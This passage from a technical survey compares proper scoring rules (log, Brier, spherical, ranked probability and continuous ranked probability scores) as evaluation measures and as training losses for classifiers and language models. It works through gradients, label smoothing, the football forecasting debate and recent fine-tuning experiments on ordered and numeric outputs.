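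For the spherical score, write $s$ for the score itself, $q_i/\lVert q\rVert$. Differentiating the numerator contributes $s(1-q_i)$, and differentiating the length in the denominator contributes $s(q_i-s^2)$. The push is the sum,

$$s\,(1-s^2).$$

This push on the correct logit also goes to zero as $q_i$ does. For two options, it is 0.001 when $q_i = 0.001$, and the table gives the push at other probabilities.

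| Probability of the correct option | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

The Brier push is greatest when the correct option has a probability of one third, and the spherical push when it has a probability of about 0.41. Under both scores, the network therefore learns mostly from cases where it is unsure, and its confident errors are barely corrected. If every training step moved the two logits by a small fixed multiple of the push, the Brier score would need about 32 times as many steps as the log score to raise the correct option from 0.001 to 0.5. A higher learning rate would not fix this, because the log and Brier pushes are equal at 0.5, so a rate high enough to correct the confident errors would be far too high there.

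A language model also starts training in the flat region, because its initial probabilities are roughly even over the whole vocabulary. With $K$ equally likely tokens, the spherical push is $1/\sqrt K$ times the log push, and the Brier push is $2/K$ times the log push. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the log push is about 180 times the spherical push and 16,000 times the Brier push.

All this applies when the probabilities come straight from the softmax, not when a model writes its confidence as text and learns from a reward.

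### How the wrong options move

The scores also differ in how they treat the wrong options. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.1, one wrong option 0.8 and another 0.1. The table shows the push on each logit, where a plus sign means training raises the logit.

| Option | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.29 | +0.121 |
| Wrong, 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.38 | −0.119 |
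| Wrong, 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.002 |

The log score lowers the favourite's logit eight times as much as the other wrong option's, in proportion to their probabilities. The spherical score lowers each in proportion to the square of its probability, so the ratio is 64 to 1. The Brier score raises the logit of the unlikely wrong option, because moving probability from the favourite to the other options reduces the loss. Averaged over many examples, the change to every logit is zero when the network reports the true probabilities. If training stops early or the network cannot fit every case, it may never reach that point.

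### Shao and colleagues' experiments

Shao and colleagues were the first to train language generation models with non-local proper scores. They score the forecast for one token at a time.

Shao and colleagues first trained standard translation and summarisation networks from scratch on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, 35.8 million English–French pairs and 311,000 news articles with summaries. On all three datasets, networks trained with the log score learned fastest and finished best, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The scores' gradients at the start of training rank in the same order, and Shao and colleagues also suggest larger early gradients as a reason for the log score's lead. They add that the learning rates and other settings came from earlier work with the log score and may not have suited the other two.

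Fine-tuning reversed the result. The researchers trained a network partway with the log score, then switched to another score for the remaining steps, keeping the total amount of training the same. On English–German, the BLEU score, which measures how much wording a translation shares with a human one, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. On English–French, it rose from 41.92 to 42.50 with the Brier score and 42.09 with the spherical score.

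The gains were larger for the LLaMA language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For these models, the researchers changed only the loss for instruction tuning, which used 52,000 instruction-response examples. ROUGE is a measure for summaries, similar to BLEU.

| Test | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, translation (mean BLEU, four directions) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, translation (mean BLEU, four directions) | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
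| LLaMA-7B, summarisation (ROUGE-1) | 28.7 | 32.2 | 30.9 |

The gains were uneven. Tuning with the spherical score raised LLaMA-7B's Chinese-to-English translation result from 13.17 to 17.95, while tuning with the Brier score raised LLaMA-13B's English-to-German result only from 29.35 to 29.54. On a test of open-ended conversation, models tuned with the Brier and spherical scores did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information. The model tuned with the log score was better at writing, role play and science questions.

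Shao and colleagues also tried the $\alpha$-power scores, a strictly proper family that gives a reward of

$$\alpha q_i^{\alpha-1}-(\alpha-1)\sum_j q_j^{\alpha}$$

and includes the Brier score at $\alpha=2$. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) lists the same family as possible training objectives. For values between 1 and 2, the push on a very unlikely correct token shrinks roughly as $q_i^{\alpha-1}$, which puts these scores between log and Brier. Values below 2 gave competitive results, and quality usually dropped noticeably above 2.

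These measure text quality and are weak evidence of whether the models' probabilities were right. BLEU depends on which words the model picks, so it can improve while the probabilities get worse. The paper's one piece of evidence on the probabilities is that when the English–German network switched to the Brier or spherical score, both of those scores improved along with BLEU, but the log score on the test set fell sharply. In ordinary training the scores move together. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* reports a correlation of −0.966 between its Brier measure, where higher is better, and cross-entropy, across checkpoints of conventionally trained models. The scores seem to diverge when training targets one of them.

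### Why bounded scores nearly ignore label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common way to keep a network from becoming overconfident. It takes a small share $\varepsilon$, often 0.1, from the correct label's target of 1 and divides it equally among all the labels. Shao and colleagues generalised this to any score by averaging the score over the softened target. If the original score is strictly proper, the best report is the softened target.

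In practice, the Brier and spherical scores penalized the networks only slightly for missing the smoothed target. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with 100 labels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, so that the target is 0.901 for the correct label and 0.001 for each of the others. A network that reports 1 for the correct label gets an expected Brier reward of 0.8020, when the best possible is 0.8119. Its expected spherical reward is 0.9010, when the best possible is 0.9011. Under the log score, the penalty is infinite. A softmax never reaches exactly zero, but even a network that gave each wrong label a probability of one in a million would have a log regret of 0.59.

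The spherical incentive also weakens as the number of labels $K$ grows. The spherical score's regret for ignoring the smoothing is about $\varepsilon^2/(2K(1-\varepsilon))$, which is less than two ten-millionths for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 32,000. The Brier regret stays near $\varepsilon^2$, or 0.01.

To restore the incentive, Shao and colleagues added a masked log term to the reward:

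$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{j:\;q_j<\varepsilon/K}\ln q_j .$$

The term applies only to labels whose probability is below $\varepsilon/K$, the smallest value in any softened target. It is negative whenever such a label exists and zero at the target, so the target remains the best report. The size of the gradient on such a label's logit stays near $\varepsilon/K$ however small the label's probability becomes, whereas the Brier gradient would shrink to zero.

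They tested this on translation into English from ten languages, with about 200,000 sentence pairs each. Networks trained with the log score and label smoothing had an average BLEU of 33.91. Fine-tuning with the plain Brier score lowered it to 33.63, and with the smoothed Brier score it was 33.80. With the masked log term, it reached 34.49. The corresponding figures for the spherical score were 33.86, 33.89 and 34.43. The best loss in this experiment combined a bounded score with a logarithmic penalty on labels that the network had nearly ruled out.

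### Is it the unobserved outcomes or the weaker correction?

Fine-tuning with a non-local score makes the loss depend on the probabilities of the unobserved tokens, and it also reduces the influence of tokens to which the model gave very low probability. Either change could explain the better translations.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested the second change without the first. They fine-tuned models with the loss $-q_i$, the negative of the observed token's probability. This linear rule is local but not proper. Its push on the correct logit is $q_i(1-q_i)$, which is also close to zero when the model is confidently wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of training on long reasoning texts, describes the linear rule as one of two widely used fine-tuning losses.

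The linear loss beat the log loss on mathematics, where the models were already strong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5 percent accuracy over five test sets with the linear loss and 22.7 percent with the log loss. Keeping the log loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well, at 38.2 percent. The two losses were about equal on medical questions. The log loss did better on puzzles that had barely appeared in the models' earlier training, where the models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent of these puzzles after training with the log loss and none after training with the linear loss.

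This resembles what Shao and colleagues found, with the log score ahead from scratch and behind in fine-tuning, but the linear loss doesn't directly account for the unobserved tokens. Shao and colleagues also tested an earlier method that sharpens the model's distribution with a local, improper loss. Its ROUGE-1 score for summaries was 40.15, close to the 40.20 of both the Brier and spherical scores and above the 39.72 of the log score. It did less well on translation, with 27.80 on English–German. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to unlikely tokens, which in fine-tuning data are often noise or a matter of style. A cleaner test would compare the full Brier score with the local loss $2(1-q_i)^2$, which has the same gradient when there are only two options.

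### Later experiments with Brier and spherical losses

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) compared the Brier score with cross-entropy in a different kind of language model. It generates text by gradually moving random vectors towards vectors that stand for words, predicting token probabilities along the way. For each dataset, all the models started from the same pretrained checkpoint and trained on about 614 million more tokens.

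The Brier models generated more predictable text. Its perplexity under GPT-2 Large, an exponential of the average log loss, fell from 53.6 to 34.9 on a dataset of web pages and from 89.9 to 80.1 on a news dataset. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so these drops alone do not show that the writing was better. The Brier models were usually worse at predicting real text. The researchers measured this in two ways on both datasets, with the word vectors either frozen or trainable, and the Brier models had higher perplexity in seven of the eight comparisons. A likely reason for both results is that the Brier score penalizes a model only slightly for neglecting rare words. The model then makes fewer odd choices in its own text, but it predicts real text worse because real text contains rare words.

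*DeciForm* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds a spherical term to the log score because the term distinguishes forecasts that concentrate their error on one wrong option from those that spread it over several. With $K$ options, the term is multiplied by $\sqrt K$ so that its gradient matches the log score's when all options are equally likely. On three datasets with 21, 77 and 150 categories, the mixed loss raised average accuracy from 71.2 to 74.2 percent for a Qwen model and from 69.0 to 71.9 percent for the smaller ModernBERT. In a separate experiment that trained several tasks together, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose by 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points. These questions have only one wrong option, so the error cannot be spread, and the small gains must have come from the different gradients, the effect of the other tasks, or chance. Each configuration was trained only once, and the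 experiments measured accuracy, not calibration.

Evidence on the probabilities themselves comes mostly from classifiers. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) added to cross-entropy a squared loss averaged over the incorrect classes. Accuracy improved on 94 of 121 tasks and calibration on 83. The added term leaves out the correct class, so it is not a Brier score, but the results suggest that training directly on the unobserved classes can help. *h-calibration* (2025) compared the log and Brier scores as losses for recalibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities after its main training. Neither score was consistently better across 17 measures of calibration.

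## The ranked probability score and sensitivity to distance

Unlike the Brier and spherical scores, the ranked probability score (RPS) accounts for the order of the outcomes. If heavy rain falls, a forecaster who was certain of light rain has an RPS loss of 2, and one who was certain of moderate rain has a loss of 1. The Brier loss is 2 for both.

### Nearer and more distant forecasts

In a 1970 paper, the decision analyst Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein defined when one forecast is more distant than another by comparing their running totals. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson explain in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) that, under this definition, moving probability towards the outcome can turn the more distant forecast into the nearer one. If the third of five outcomes occurs, moving 0.1 from the first outcome to the second makes a forecast nearer, and so does moving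 0.1 from the fifth to the third. Moving 0.1 from the second to the fourth does not, because the probability ends up just as far from the outcome on the other side.

Many pairs of forecasts can't be compared in this way. For example, one forecast might put all its probability on the second outcome, while another puts half on the third and half on the fifth. Neither is more distant than the other under the definition, so a distance-sensitive score can rank them either way.

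The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the RPS in 1969, and Allan Murphy rewrote it a year later in a form that makes its sensitivity to distance easy to see. In terms of the forecast's running totals $Q_k$, the loss when outcome $i$ occurs is

$$L_{\text{RPS}}=\sum_{k<i}Q_k^2+\sum_{k\ge i}(1-Q_k)^2 .$$

The ranked probability score adds up the squared differences between a forecast's cumulative probabilities and their targets, which are 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. A more distant forecast has cumulative probabilities that are at least as high below the outcome and no higher from the outcome upwards. None of its squared differences can be smaller, and at least one must be larger, so it gets a worse score.

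### A Brier score for every threshold

Because the RPS is a sum of single-term Brier scores, one for each event "the outcome is $k$ or lower", its regret is the sum of their regrets. If $P_k$ is the true running total, this is

$$R_{\text{RPS}}=\sum_{k}(Q_k-P_k)^2 .$$

Distance therefore affects the regret as well as the loss. Suppose light, moderate and heavy rain have true probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Wrongly moving 0.1 from heavy to moderate rain gives an RPS regret of 0.01, and moving it from heavy to light gives 0.02. The Brier regret is 0.02 in both cases. In general, changing an honest report by moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ by $d$ categories gives a regret of $d\varepsilon^2$ under the RPS and $2\varepsilon^2$ under the Brier score.

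With three outcomes, the RPS is simply the Brier score without its middle term. The first threshold separates the first outcome from the other two, and the second threshold separates the last outcome from the other two, which leaves

$$L_{\text{RPS}}=(q_1-y_1)^2+(q_3-y_3)^2 .$$

The score stays strictly proper because the first and last probabilities fix the middle one.

Epstein derived the ranked probability score from a decision problem rather than from the Brier score. As Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Epstein started with a choice between paying for protection and risking a larger loss from bad weather, then extended the problem from two kinds of weather to any number. The score measured the expected benefit to people who acted on the forecast, which guaranteed that it was strictly proper.

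This origin explains why near misses might deserve credit. Suppose a river can reach four levels, and a farm floods at level 2, a road at level 3 and a town at level 4. If the river reaches level 4, a confident forecast of level 3 is wrong only about the town, while a confident forecast of level 1 is wrong about all three. Their RPS losses are 1 and 3, because RPS measures the distance between a confident forecast and the outcome by the number of thresholds the forecast got wrong.

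The RPS counts every step between neighbouring categories equally, which may not suit the problem. If the categories are no damage, minor damage and total loss, the second step probably matters much more than the first. Multiplying each threshold's term by its own positive weight corrects for this and keeps the score strictly proper. Replacing the Brier score at each threshold with the log score gives the ranked logarithmic score, the name used in the scoringrules documentation. This score is also strictly proper and sensitive to distance, but it has no upper limit, whereas the RPS is bounded because its terms are Brier scores.

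### From categories to continuous quantities

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), in which an integral over thresholds replaces the sum, to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $x$, and $y$ is the observed value, then

$$L_{\text{CRPS}}=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| ,$$

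where $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from the forecast.

In the second form, the first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second term, which is subtracted, is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, so it reduces the loss more when the forecast is more spread out. The same formula works for the RPS if neighbouring categories are one unit apart. For the forecast (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0), when the third outcome occurs, the average distance to the outcome is 0.4 and the average distance between two draws is 0.64. The loss is therefore 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, as in the table that introduced the four scores.

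The CRPS does not need a density, so it can score a rainfall forecast that gives a positive probability to exactly zero rain, which density-based scores handle poorly. It can also be estimated from samples, so it can serve as a training loss for models that can only generate samples.

The choice of units determines what counts as a large distance. In Du's wind example, when the observed speed was between about 11.5 and 11.9, the CRPS favoured one forecast if it was scored on speed and the other if it was scored on power. This happened because cubing speed to get power stretches the distances between high speeds much more than those between low speeds. Users of the CRPS therefore have to choose the scale on which errors matter, just as users of the RPS have to decide whether the categories are evenly spaced.

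### Does the RPS reward a retreat to the middle?

The ranked probability score gives credit for near misses, but an unsure forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. Shifting probability to the middle might seem most appealing when the outcome will be at one extreme or the other, because the middle is never far from either. Suppose three ordered outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table shows the regret of several reports.

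| Report | RPS | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lopsided (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Partial retreat (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Certain of the middle (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | infinite |
| Certain of one end (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |

Moving probability to the middle never improves the expected score under any of these rules, and it doesn't protect the forecaster against a bad result either. Under the RPS, the honest report gives a loss of 0.5 whichever end occurs, while putting all the probability on the middle gives a loss of 1.

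But the RPS penalises forecasting the middle outcome less than the other scores do. Putting all the probability on the middle, which cannot happen, has the same RPS regret as putting it all on one end, which happens half the time. The Brier regret is three times as large for the middle as for the end, because the Brier score includes a separate term for the middle outcome, which the RPS lacks.

The same thing happens with more categories. If the truth is evenly split between the two ends, every true running total before the last is 0.5. A report that is certain of any one category gets each of these totals wrong by 0.5, so with five categories the regret is 1.0 for all five such reports. The honest report still has a lower expected RPS than any of them, but the score does little to keep a model that cannot represent two separate peaks from putting its probability in the empty middle.

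### Distance rewards that cause misreporting

A simpler way to reward near misses is to charge a forecaster for the average distance between the forecast and the outcome,

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_j q_j\,|j-i| .$$

This is the earth mover's distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is the least movement needed to put all the forecast's probability on the outcome, measured as probability times the distance it moves. It is also the first term of the RPS in its expected-distance form, without the credit for spread.

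The loss is not proper. Let $D_j=\sum_i p_i|j-i|$ be the average distance from category $j$ to the outcome. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_j q_j D_j ,$$

which is linear in the report. The forecaster can therefore do no better than put all the probability on the category with the smallest $D_j$. This category is the median, the point with at least half of the true probability at or below it and at least half at or above it.

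Suppose the true probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The average distances $D_j$ are then 1, 0.9 and 1, so the report with the lowest expected distance puts all its probability on the middle outcome, which has only a 10 percent chance. Its expected distance is 0.90, compared with 0.99 for an honest report. Under the RPS, the honest report has the lower expected loss, 0.495 compared with 0.90 for certainty about the middle outcome.

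The earth mover's distance to a single outcome is also $\sum_k|Q_k-Y_k|$, which is the RPS with absolute values in place of squares. Each term is a linear score for the yes-or-no event at threshold $k$, so the best report rounds that event's probability to 0 or 1. In the example, the true running totals of 0.45 and 0.55 become 0 and 1, which puts all the probability in the middle category. With a penalty on the squared distance $(j-i)^2$, the best report also puts all the probability in one category, the one nearest the mean.

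Another approach rewards the probability that the forecast gives to values close to the outcome. Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed a weather score of this kind in 1999. It is also linear in the forecast and encourages forecasters to exaggerate the peaks of their distributions.

If a model could train against the full true distribution, the earth mover's distance would be zero only when the model reported that distribution. Training data usually contain one outcome per case, however, and the average distance to single outcomes is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the median. Training on this distance therefore encourages misreporting, towards false certainty rather than caution. The spread term in the RPS removes this incentive.

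### The football debate

The best-known dispute about distance-sensitive scores concerns football, where a match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. Constantinou and Fenton argued in *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules* (2012) that these results are ordered, because a team one goal ahead is closer to a draw than to a defeat. They recommended the RPS, which became perhaps the most popular score for football forecasts.

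They supported this with five hypothetical matches, each with a known result and two rival forecasts. In the most contentious case, the home team wins. One forecast gave probabilities of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10 to a home win, a draw and an away win, and the other gave 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first because it was more indicative of a home win, even though it gave that result a lower probability. The RPS also ranks the first forecast better, but only just, with a loss of 0.195 against 0.200. The log and Brier scores rank the second better.

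Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replied that one result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities of all three results. A forecast that gives a home win a probability of 100 percent gets a perfect score if the home team wins, but it was a bad forecast if a draw had a 10 percent chance. Wheatcroft also pointed out that the RPS would favour the first forecast in the contentious case even if a home win were certain and a draw impossible.

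Constantinou and Fenton also imagined a gambler betting against an away win, who would do better with the first forecast because it gave that bet a 90 percent chance instead of 80. Wheatcroft answered that such a gambler should score the yes-or-no forecast "away win or not" separately. This is a good reason to score a forecast according to its use, but it doesn't count against the RPS in particular. The RPS for football is the sum of two such scores, one for "home win or not" and one for "away win or not". It is a poor match for someone who bets on draws, because it has no separate term for them.

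Wheatcroft then ran two simulations to measure how quickly each score identifies a perfect forecaster. The first used the five pairs of forecasts. For each simulated match, the computer picked one forecast from a pair by coin toss and drew the result from it. The perfect forecaster reported that forecast, and the imperfect one reported the other. After a number of matches, Wheatcroft checked which forecaster had the lower average loss under each score.

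The log score was at least as good as the RPS in nearly every comparison. The RPS did worst when comparing forecasts of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 with forecasts of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, which differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.40. The log and Brier scores performed about equally well on this pair, and the RPS improved much less with additional matches. By a normal approximation, identifying the perfect forecaster 95 percent of the time takes about 105 matches with the log or Brier score and about 170 with the RPS.

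A home win is no evidence of which of these two forecasts is right, since both give it a probability of 0.6. The log and Brier scores rate the forecasts equally when the home team wins. The RPS gives a better score to the forecast with less probability on an away win, which adds noise to the comparison.

In the second, more realistic simulation, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probabilities and repeatedly drew one match's probabilities to serve as the truth and generate a result. The imperfect forecast came from another match whose probabilities for the three outcomes differed from the true ones by less than a set limit on average. The limits were 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. At the two smallest limits, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. At the two largest, the Brier score and the RPS generally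 did not differ significantly, and the log score still tended to do better than both.

The log score had a built-in advantage in these tests because one of the two forecasters always gave the true probabilities. The forecaster with the lower total log loss is the one whose forecasts made the observed results more likely. If both are equally likely beforehand to be the perfect one, no other way of choosing can be right more often, apart from differences in how ties are counted. The simulations therefore show that distance sensitivity wastes some information when the aim is to find the true probabilities from limited data. They don't settle which score to use when every forecaster is wrong, which Wheatcroft left mostly to future work.

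### Outcomes near the median

Du objects that the CRPS can give a good score to a forecast that assigned the outcome zero probability. For a given forecast, the spread term is the same for every outcome, so the loss depends on the outcome only through the average distance $\mathbb E|X-y|$. This distance is smallest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast put little or no probability there.

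The RPS behaves in the same way. Suppose a forecast for five ordered outcomes is (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.25). The loss is 0.625 if the third outcome occurs and 1.125 if the first occurs, even though the third had a probability of 0 and the first had a probability of 0.25.

Du compares two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. Suppose the outcome falls near one of the second forecast's humps but in the gap between the first forecast's humps, where the first forecast put almost no probability. The CRPS still gives the first forecast the better score. Du argues that this contradicts the common claim that the CRPS rewards putting high probability on values near the outcome.

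Du's pair of forecasts does not contradict Staël von Holstein's definition. The definition does not apply to the pair, because moving probability towards the outcome is not enough to turn either forecast into the other. According to Du, Staël von Holstein noted that his definition was rather restrictive and that the RPS would not be sensitive to distance under an alternative one. The guarantee is therefore narrower than the term suggests.

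Du also considers fitting a model when the outcome is always 0 and the model can only shift the centre of a two-humped forecast. Minimising the CRPS would place the centre at 0, while the log score would place a hump there. Leaving the true value in the gap between the humps, as the CRPS does, is a serious fault if the purpose is to find out which values are likely. It matters less if the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. With narrow humps 2 units apart, centring the forecast on the truth puts all the probability about 1 unit away. Placing a hump over the truth puts half the probability there and half about 2 units away, so the average distance is almost the same.

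### Where near misses matter

Ranked scores are best justified when the categories are grades or amounts and larger errors matter more. Carvalho and colleagues used the RPS to reward peer reviewers for honesty when nobody can check a manuscript's true quality. Their method compares each reviewer's grade with the others'. If one reviewer gives a manuscript 10 out of 10, another who gave it 9 seems more accurate than one who gave it 1, but a rule that rewards only exact agreement would give the 9 and the 1 the same score.

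The method turns each grade into a forecast of the other reviewers' grades. With five possible grades, from 0 to 4, and no prior information, it gives the reviewer's own grade a probability of 2/6 and each other grade 1/6. It then scores this forecast against every other reviewer's grade. If reviewers believe their colleagues' grades follow these probabilities, a strictly proper score makes the honest grade the best one to report.

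Suppose four reviewers give grades of 0, 0, 1 and 4. A rule that rewards only exact agreement gives the first two reviewers 1 point each and the other two nothing. With the RPS, converted so that higher is better, the scores are 9.17, 9.17, 8.42 and 8.17. The reviewer who gave a 1 scores higher than the one who gave a 4, although neither matched another reviewer's grade.

The effect that Du describes appears here too. A reviewer who gives a grade of 0 has a loss of 0.83 when a colleague also gives 0, but only 0.50 when the colleague gives 1, because 1 is the median of the first reviewer's forecast. This gives the reviewer no reason to report a different grade, since the reviewer cannot choose what the colleague reports.

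Similar reasoning applies to forecasts of a final ranking. *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Van Eetvelde and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of the RPS for predictions made before a tournament begins. This version gives credit to predictions that are only slightly wrong, such as placing the eventual winner second.

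## Fine-tuning language models on ordered and numeric outcomes

The RPS and CRPS compare cumulative probabilities, but a language model computes probabilities one token at a time. To train a model on either score, researchers must either compute the total probability it gives to all outcomes up to each threshold or estimate the score without that total.

### Cumulative probabilities from levels and digits

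When each level has its own token, the cumulative probabilities are running totals of the token probabilities. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, asked 19 models how confident climate scientists were in 770 claims, with the letters A to D standing for four levels of confidence. They used the probabilities of the four letters to compute the RPS and the variance of the level, which measures how spread out a forecast is, whether or not it is right. They used both measures only for evaluation, but the RPS computed this way could also serve as a training loss.

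This also works for numbers if each token stands for a range of values. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) turned part of a small Qwen model's vocabulary into 1,024 ordered bins and trained the model to forecast time series with quantile losses. A quantile loss scores the forecast at one quantile, such as the value the outcome should fall below 10 percent of the time. Averaging the loss over all quantiles gives half the CRPS, and the model trained on nine quantiles. *Baguan-TS* (2026), a forecasting model that does not use language, computes the CRPS directly from its bin probabilities and the distances between bins.

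Numbers written in digits need another step. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, give every number the same length by adding leading zeros. A three-digit number is then at most 237 if it starts with 0 or 1, if it starts with 2 and continues with 0, 1 or 2, or if it starts with 23 and ends in 7 or less. So

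$$P(Y\le 237)=P(d_1<2)+P(d_1=2)\,P(d_2<3\mid 2)+P(d_1=2)\,P(d_2=3\mid 2)\,P(d_3\le 7\mid 23).$$

For example, if the first term is 0.3 and the other two are 0.5 × 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, the cumulative probability is 0.58. A single pass through the model with the digits of 237 as input gives all the probabilities in the formula. The amount of computation depends on the number of digits, not on how many values lie below the threshold.

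With four digits there are 9,999 thresholds, too many to compute at every training step. Yan and colleagues therefore choose $m$ thresholds at random and estimate the CRPS as

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta_{k_j}}{\pi(k_j)}\big(F(k_j)-\mathbf 1\{y\le k_j\}\big)^2 ,$$

where $F(k)$ is the forecast probability of a value up to $k$, $\Delta_k$ is the gap between $k$ and the next value, and $\pi(k)$ is the probability of choosing $k$. Dividing by $\pi(k)$ makes the estimate and its gradient correct on average.

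### Scoring sampled outputs

The expected-distance form of the CRPS needs only samples from the model, not cumulative probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a reward. The model writes 12 numbers for each input. The reward for each number is the score of all 12 minus the score of the other 11, so numbers that improve the set get a higher reward.

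Suppose the right answer is 5 and the model outputs 3, 4 and 8. Squared error gives them rewards of −4, −1 and −9, so 8 gets the worst reward. The CRPS reward gives 0.11 to 3 and 0.36 to both 4 and 8. Although 8 is the farthest from the answer, it is the only output above 5, whereas 3 adds little to a set that already includes 4.

This reward slightly favours forecasts that are too narrow. The formula averages the distance over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself, so with $K$ samples the spread term is too small by a factor of $(K-1)/K$. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.7, the best report is then about 0.718 with 12 samples and 0.9 with two. Leaving out the self-pairs corrects this. For two samples $X_1$ and $X_2$, the corrected loss, known as the fair CRPS, is

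$$\tfrac12\big(|X_1-y|+|X_2-y|-|X_1-X_2|\big).$$

### Adding distance to cross-entropy

Many numeric models are trained with cross-entropy over bins. *Improving Significant Wave Height Prediction Using Chronos Models* (2025) points out that this loss ignores the order of the bins, so the model has to learn from the data which ones are close together. Some researchers add a distance penalty to help the model learn this.

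One such penalty is the Number Token Loss, which *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes and adds to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3. One version penalizes the average distance between the predicted and correct digits. But distances between digits can differ greatly from distances between numbers. For example, 199 and 200 differ by 1, while their digits differ by 1, 9 and 9.

The penalty also makes the loss improper, because average distance is lowest for a forecast concentrated at the median. If the last digit of a measurement is equally likely to be any of the ten, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives 4 and 5 a probability of about 12.5 percent each, and 0 and 9 about 7 percent each. A second version of the penalty uses the squared error of the forecast's average digit, which is the same for a forecast split evenly between 3 and 7 as for one that puts all its probability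 on 5.

*Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss* (2024) replaced cross-entropy with the earth mover's distance. The resulting point forecasts were worse than those from cross-entropy on only 2 of 22 datasets. This loss favours the median, so it should do well on point forecasts, and the result is not evidence that the full distributions were right.

The training target can also encode the distance between outcomes. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to estimate the probability that a statement is true, using one token for each bin of probabilities. They replaced each exact label with a narrow bell curve spread over the neighbouring bins, then trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this target. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model reports the true distribution blurred by the bell curve. The blurring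 makes the reported distribution slightly too wide but hardly changes its mean, except near the ends of the scale. Wang and colleagues use this mean as the final answer. When the whole target distribution is known, blurring is unnecessary. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) computes the correct next-token probabilities from the known distribution and trains on them with cross-entropy.

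### Cross-entropy against the CRPS

Yan and colleagues compared cross-entropy with two ranked losses on the same digits. They drew each outcome from 10,000 possible values between −2 and 2, using a distribution with two humps whose position and width depended on the input. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure the error in the model's whole forecast. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 exact labels, three times with each loss, for 2,250 updates. For every loss, they kept the version with the lowest CRPS on validation data.

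The first ranked loss was the CRPS estimated from two random thresholds per label, one in each half of the range. The second, threshold cross-entropy, used thresholds chosen the same way but replaced the squared error with the log score. The table shows averages over the three runs, and lower values are better.

| Training loss | Test CRPS | Error in cumulative probabilities (thousandths) | Log loss | Updates at best version |
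|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the digits | 0.2165 | 3.4 | 7.84 | 750–800 |
| CRPS, two thresholds | 0.2197 | 5.8 | 8.16 | 1,900–2,050 |
| Threshold cross-entropy | 0.2219 | 6.9 | 8.18 | 1,850–2,050 |

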